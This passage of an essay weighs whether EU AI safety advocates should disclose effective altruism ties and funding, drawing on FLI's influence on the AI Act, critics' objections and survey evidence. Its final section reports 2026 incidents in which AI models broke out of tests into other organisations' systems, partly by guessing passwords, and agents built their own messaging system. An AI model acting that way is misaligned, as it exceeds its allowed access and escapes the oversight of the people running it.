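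Openness won't stop an opponent determined to find a scandal, as other non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in Brussels discovered in November 2026. A working group of the European Parliament had spent a year looking into EU money for NGOs. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter from a public affairs consultancy, reports that the group examined 119 contracts, flagged 63 for "reputational risk" and found no wrongdoing. Newspapers still carried stories of "secret contracts", after the members drafting the report gave parts of it to selected outlets. The centre-right EPP Group, which had asked for the inquiry, announced the result under the title *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers’ expense* (2026). Mulder is openly hostile to the inquiry, and the money was public, not private. But if politicians will attack grants that broke no rule, an AI safety group that publishes its funders should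 expect some bad headlines too. It can at least answer them without having to explain why it kept its funders secret.

### Deceiving officials

The calculation includes only the harm that hiding does to the advocate and her allies. It leaves out the official, who is trying to decide how far to trust the advice. If an official asks whether a think tank has EA funding and gets a false answer, she loses information she had decided was relevant, even if p is zero. She may be wrong about its relevance, and the advocate could explain why the funding doesn't affect the proposal, but the advocate isn't entitled to decide for her.

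This objection is especially serious for AI safety advocates, because they ask AI companies to report incidents and disclose risks that the companies would rather keep quiet. A company could make the same calculation about a failed safety test, and would often find that it was better off hiding the result.

The objection doesn't require advocates to volunteer everything. Officials don't expect a trade union lobbyist to open with his religion, and few would feel deceived to learn of it later. Moral beliefs that led someone into AI policy are similar. Funding, employers and formal affiliations are different because they give other people some power over what the advocate says. An advocate who has no EA funding now but hopes to work next for an EA organisation falls between the two and is a harder case. Neither the register nor ordinary good manners settles what she should say unprompted, though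 she should answer truthfully if asked.

### The community behind the advocates

On Saturday 7 February 2026, EA Belgium held an event for Brussels policy professionals under the effective altruism name. The event's web page, *EA Summit*, invited people from EU institutions, think tanks, consultancies and NGOs to explore "how effective altruism can inform EU policymaking", with no prior knowledge of the movement needed. The advertised programme covered AI governance, biosecurity and animal welfare, with workshops on applying EA principles to policy and careers. The organisers planned for 100 to 150 people, mostly with at least five years' work experience, and had help from the Centre for Effective Altruism's events team.

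The organisers don't seem to have published an attendance figure or an account of how the day went. The summit is therefore evidence only that people who know Brussels thought the name was usable. Anyone who strongly disliked the name would have stayed away. The summit also took place less than two months before MLex's article and well before Washington's attack, so people might respond differently to the same invitation now.

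Events like this need people who are willing to speak under the EA name, and every advocate who hides it makes such events harder to hold. If respected policy experts keep quiet about EA, officials will know the movement mainly through Sam Bankman-Fried and its critics. The label then becomes harder to admit to, so more people hide it. Staying quiet may be sensible for each advocate, but it can still leave the next one worse off.

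In the memo on EA in the age of AGI, the web programme director of 80,000 Hours argued that the community's survival matters because nobody yet has a settled plan for making advanced AI go well. The field therefore needs people who can judge new situations, and a community that rewards them for doing what is right even when they could gain money or status by doing otherwise. A commenter who makes grants at Open Philanthropy added that effective altruists in AI safety still outperform others, person for person, in founding new research agendas. Both work on building the movement, and neither offered figures. Another commenter noted that people no longer need EA as a reason to work on AI safety, but expected that to change as the moral questions get harder.

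The post lamenting that former effective altruists now call themselves only AI safety people gives a lightly fictionalised account of a retreat of about 25 people, held by a local EA group that had taken a neutral name. Three or four were vegetarian or vegan, where the author would once have expected about 70%, and a talk on earning money to give away met with polite puzzlement. More seriously, the author had met people who finished an introductory AI safety course apparently unaware that existential risk was a concern. The author accepts that many people needn't put EA in the foreground, but objects to those who disparage the movement or present a substitute for so long that they come to believe in it.

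A Brussels group that describes itself neutrally risks hiring able people who never learn why its founders cared about loss of control. In a negotiation over the AI Act, they might give up the provision on loss of control first, because officials find it the strangest. The group could prevent this by using neutral language in public and teaching staff the full argument in private, but a journalist who found out could reasonably call that covert.

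## Evidence on whether the labels cost influence, and what critics object to

Advocates who want to drop the effective altruism (EA) label and those who want to state it disagree partly about facts, namely whether the label has reduced anyone's influence over EU law and whether critics would relent if advocates dropped it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the best test of the first question, because it made its main requests before the bad press of November 2022 and the EU adopted the AI Act afterwards.

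### What FLI asked for and what the Act contains

FLI got much of what it wanted on general-purpose AI, but through different provisions. It had asked that such systems meet Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The adopted Act applies that article only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. That chapter goes beyond FLI's request for the largest models, because it includes duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, which Article 15 doesn't mention.

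FLI got about half of what it wanted on manipulation. Brakel and Uuk had asked for the law to count harm to society. Brakel also thought that banning only "subliminal" techniques, as the draft did, would leave loopholes, according to Politico's article on FLI, as relayed by the Armenian site NEWS.am. Article 5 of the adopted Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones, and covers significant harm to a group of people as well as to one person. It doesn't mention harm to society as a whole. The 2025 code of practice came closer to FLI's request. It makes the manipulation of large populations one of four risks that signatories with the most capable models must always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

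Politico credited FLI with influence over some of the most disputed parts of the Act and reported that Google and Microsoft had lost. Kai Zenner, who advised the centre-right MEP Axel Voss on the Act, told Politico that FLI's staff were "rather pragmatic" and had "legal and technical expertise". He said they were "sometimes a bit too worried about technology" but raised "a lot of good points". Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the Parliament's work on the law, was already pushing for a broader ban on manipulation.

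Zenner's complaint is a mild version of the "doomer" charge, and he still took FLI seriously. But he is one adviser, and he gave his opinion before the article came out, so it isn't evidence of how he or his colleagues treated FLI once they had read about its links to EA.

### Other explanations for the result

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, within weeks of Politico's article. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter in the Commission, blames that timing for many of the law's faults. He gave his account to the Neue Zürcher Zeitung in September 2025, and Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a blog post hostile to the Act, summarises it. The member states were a week from settling their position when ChatGPT appeared. Its release created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged "apocalyptic scenarios", and FLI's pause letter followed in March 2023. Because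 the Parliament's and Commission's terms were about to end, lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models to the nearly finished law instead of starting a separate one.

Mazzini now doubts that the EU should have regulated AI technology at all, so he has some reason to describe the late additions as panic. His account also omits that the position the member states adopted on 6 December 2022 already applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, with the details left to the Commission. They adopted it six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for ChatGPT to have prompted that provision. ChatGPT probably explains why the final rules are so prominent, but the exemption FLI had opposed was already being removed.

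FLI also wrote the pause letter, so any effect the letter had on the Act is part of FLI's influence. If Mazzini is right that the letter added to the pressure, FLI changed the Act through publicity as well as meetings. In April 2023 a group of MEPs working on the Act published their own letter, in which they called for political action on very powerful AI but rejected some of FLI's more alarming statements.

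Industry lobbied in the other direction. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by Bram Vranken of the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that in 2023 companies and their associations accounted for 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI, up from 56% in 2019–22, and for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on it. The French start-up Mistral AI hired a former French digital minister, Cédric O, who helped turn the French government against rules for the most advanced models. The companies' main arguments were about innovation and competitiveness. This lobbying can explain any shortfall in what FLI got from the final negotiations, without reference to EA.

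Something similar happened with the code of practice. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, nearly 400 organisations took part, but the AI Office invited only model providers to dedicated workshops with the people leading the drafting, apart from one workshop for civil society groups after the third draft. In the ordinary meetings, civil society groups had to submit questions in advance and could respond to other speakers only with emojis. These rules would have limited a think tank with an excellent reputation as much as one with an EA funder.

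### Why FLI's success doesn't settle the question

FLI did well after November 2022, but that doesn't show that the press coverage did it no harm. The relevant comparison is with how FLI would have done if Politico had never written about it, and ChatGPT changed the whole debate at almost the same moment. Suppose that ChatGPT alone would have raised the number of MEPs willing to meet FLI from 20 to 60, and that the coverage put off 15 of them. FLI would have seen the number more than double, to 45, and might have concluded that the article was harmless. (The figures are invented.)

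FLI is also unusually well protected because its large endowment could keep its Brussels staff employed through a bad year, whereas a new think tank might lose its only useful contact. Officials don't publish the names of people they leave off invitation lists, so the public record shows the meetings that took place but not who was excluded.

A better test would use published records of meetings with officials to compare groups known for EA ties with similar groups that have none, before and after November 2022. Nobody seems to have done this. Even if someone did, the records would not show whether officials discounted the advice they heard.

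The coverage didn't shut FLI out. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted Risto Uuk as a critic of the Commission's closeness to big technology companies. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* describes a discussion Uuk had with Brando Benifei, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, and Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament. PauseAI is a campaign group writing about its own cause, and MEPs who found the subject ridiculous presumably stayed away. But the account suggests that some senior MEPs will discuss catastrophe with people whom others call doomers.

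### Surveys of EA's reputation

The available surveys of EA's reputation are nearly all American. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 on EA and related people and organisations. An earlier review of polling and campus interviews, *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?*, found that most Americans had never heard of EA. Of 233 survey respondents who had, only 13 mentioned FTX or Sam Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. The review also covered a Rethink Priorities survey of educated and well-informed Americans, conducted in the months after FTX failed.

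*Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* cites a YouGov poll in which 81% of those who said they had heard of EA approved of it. This is weaker evidence of EA's popularity than it seems, because people often tell pollsters they have heard of things they haven't, and anyone guessing from the name "effective altruism" will probably guess that it is good.

None of these surveys sampled EU officials, MEPs or their staff, and most predate the events of 2026. They suggest that the public has little opinion of EA, good or bad. But Brussels professionals have to read Politico and MLex for work, so they are far more likely to know about FTX and the reported EA links of AI Office staff. Americans who had heard of FTX seemed to think worse of EA than those who hadn't. If the same is true in Brussels, the polls understate how much the label hurts advocates with the people they meet.

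### What AlgorithmWatch objects to

Avoiding the labels would help most with critics who dislike only the labels. The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch has broader objections, which it set out in a September 2025 position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*.

In the paper, AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from powerful AI seriously, agrees that future people matter, and is willing to use forecasting and other quantitative methods. But it objects to how longtermists and effective altruists set priorities. It defines longtermism as the view that effects on the far future should "dominate decision-making", and gives the example of preferring a small cut in the probability of extinction to building a hospital.

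Loi and colleagues' central argument is that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by the number of people who might ever live gives a result that exceeds any benefit to people alive today. Respect for living people's rights is therefore outweighed in every case, before anyone has looked at the details. They add that the probability is only an opinion, since nobody can observe repeated trials of superintelligent AI as one can with coin flips. They also think the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations, they argue, could weaken democracy, which could stop countries from cooperating and leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI but say longtermists give it far less attention. They concede that the claim of bias needs empirical research.

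The multiplication argument is a good objection to the strongest form of longtermism, but it has much less force against someone who expects a disaster soon. Beth Barnes, who heads METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said on a podcast that "even if you only care about current humans, the stakes are very high" (quoted in the Irish Times's Brussels column, March 2026). The objection about rights and democracy is harder for advocates to answer, because they could accept it on their own terms and would then have to spend their money differently.

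AlgorithmWatch's other complaint is about that money. Its paper says that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and it lists FLI and Open Philanthropy as influential organisations in AI policy. Its main example of political influence is from the US, where an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz on Senator Martin Heinrich's staff in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, but this is weak evidence of influence because he had already co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019. The paper relies on Politico and on the European AI & Society Fund, which gives grants to rights groups, for its claims about the broader spread of EA ideas, staff and money.

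All these objections would still apply if every effective altruist in Brussels adopted the "AI safety" label. FLI already denies being an EA organisation, but AlgorithmWatch still discusses it in a passage on EA's influence. Full disclosure wouldn't answer the objections either.

The Brussels watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory criticises Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Commission in its reports on the Act and the code, which don't mention effective altruism. It is only one group, but it has investigated AI lobbying in detail and could have raised the subject.

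### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, makes the harsher charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives talked up future catastrophe to distract politicians from discrimination, disinformation and deepfakes. He points out that the Commission's 2021 documents didn't list the collapse of society among AI's risks, but its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of extinction in September 2023 and later pushed to weaken the Act.

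The sequence is suggestive, but Kayser-Bril offers no evidence that the first speech led to the later policy, and he presents the executives' motives partly as conjecture. He thinks apocalyptic talk helped the companies that make general-purpose models, whereas Mazzini thinks it produced too many rules for those models. The lobbying record fits Mazzini's view better on this point, since the companies fought those rules in private. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT could have increased both investment in AI and fear of it, without the fear causing the investment.

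Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the crowding-out claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

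Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table gives the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines.

| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
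| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

("Significant" here means after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, because testing more of them makes a chance result more likely.) The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the third study, participants in every group still rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

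The only result that supports crowding out is the 0.42-point fall in the second study. The third study was larger and didn't reproduce it. Its published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one looks unlikely. But the third study had no British participants, and only the second included any Europeans.

The experiments are good evidence about what ordinary readers worry about after seeing a few headlines, but they don't show how officials divide their time. A reader can worry about a second risk without worrying less about the first, but an AI Office with a fixed staff can't put the same expert on two investigations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open the effects on funding and regulatory attention.

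The code of practice is a better place to look for that kind of crowding out. Its second draft had one list of risks that providers had to assess and a weaker list of risks for them to consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the weaker list. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the third draft moved it there and kept loss of human oversight on the compulsory list. The final code kept a similar division. The drafting therefore downgraded a present harm but not a catastrophic risk, though the companies asked for the change and there is no sign that safety groups did. Advocates who care about loss of control could reasonably answer the distraction charge by campaigning to return discrimination to the compulsory list.

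FLI set a precedent for that in 2021, when it backed the European Digital Rights statement on bias and discrimination. Brakel told the EA Forum that near-term and future concerns "can go hand in hand" and that he had generally found people in Brussels receptive. Uuk gave a practical reason for working together. If a general-purpose model is biased, every product built on it may inherit the bias, so someone worried about discrimination also has reason to want rules for the model. FLI's support for the statement shows that a group worried about extinction could support a rights agenda without giving up its own. But signing a statement takes little effort, and FLI did it before the hostile coverage, so it isn't evidence that rights groups would welcome the same signature now.

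### After the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity exercise, partly by guessing passwords. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar cases. Advocates had previously had to defend loss of control as a prediction, but officials now had recent events to discuss.

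Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle in August that the EU counts losing control of AI among the most serious security risks. "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," she added, according to The Express Tribune's *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (2026). In September von der Leyen told the Parliament that she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission nonetheless saw no need for new safeguards, because providers must already deal with loss of control from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Office can act on a model still in testing and not yet on the market.

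The worry has spread well beyond groups with EA ties. *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026), published on 8 September by CEPS, an established Brussels think tank, says that fears of losing control have worsened with AI agents. CEPS is unlikely to be seen as a doomer organisation, since its corporate members include Google, Meta and Microsoft. But it also describes the debate over AI's risks as "becoming divisive", which suggests that the incidents made the subject respectable without producing agreement. A few days later, EUalive's editor wrote in *Will superintelligence kill us?* (2026) that a debate among specialists had "reached ordinary politics". He added that the companies warning of danger wanted Washington to restrict cheaper open-weight rivals, whose models anyone can download.

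Some of the new discussion is about risks from groups of AI systems, not just the usual single rogue machine. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that built a messaging system during tests. He compares the AI Act's focus on individual models to bank regulation before the financial crisis, when supervisors checked each bank but missed the danger in the system as a whole.

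In March, Luca Bertuzzi wrote about EA's "catastrophist" agenda in the AI Office. By October he was reporting on the lab incidents, in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Four days later, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Uuk and Benifei for a podcast on who should pay when an AI agent causes damage. The Commission left that question open when it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Benifei wants clearer rules and deterrent fines rather than a ban on research. People who expect extinction may find that inadequate, but it is close to FLI's ordinary work in Brussels, where it was sending the Commission comments on AI liability by January 2022.
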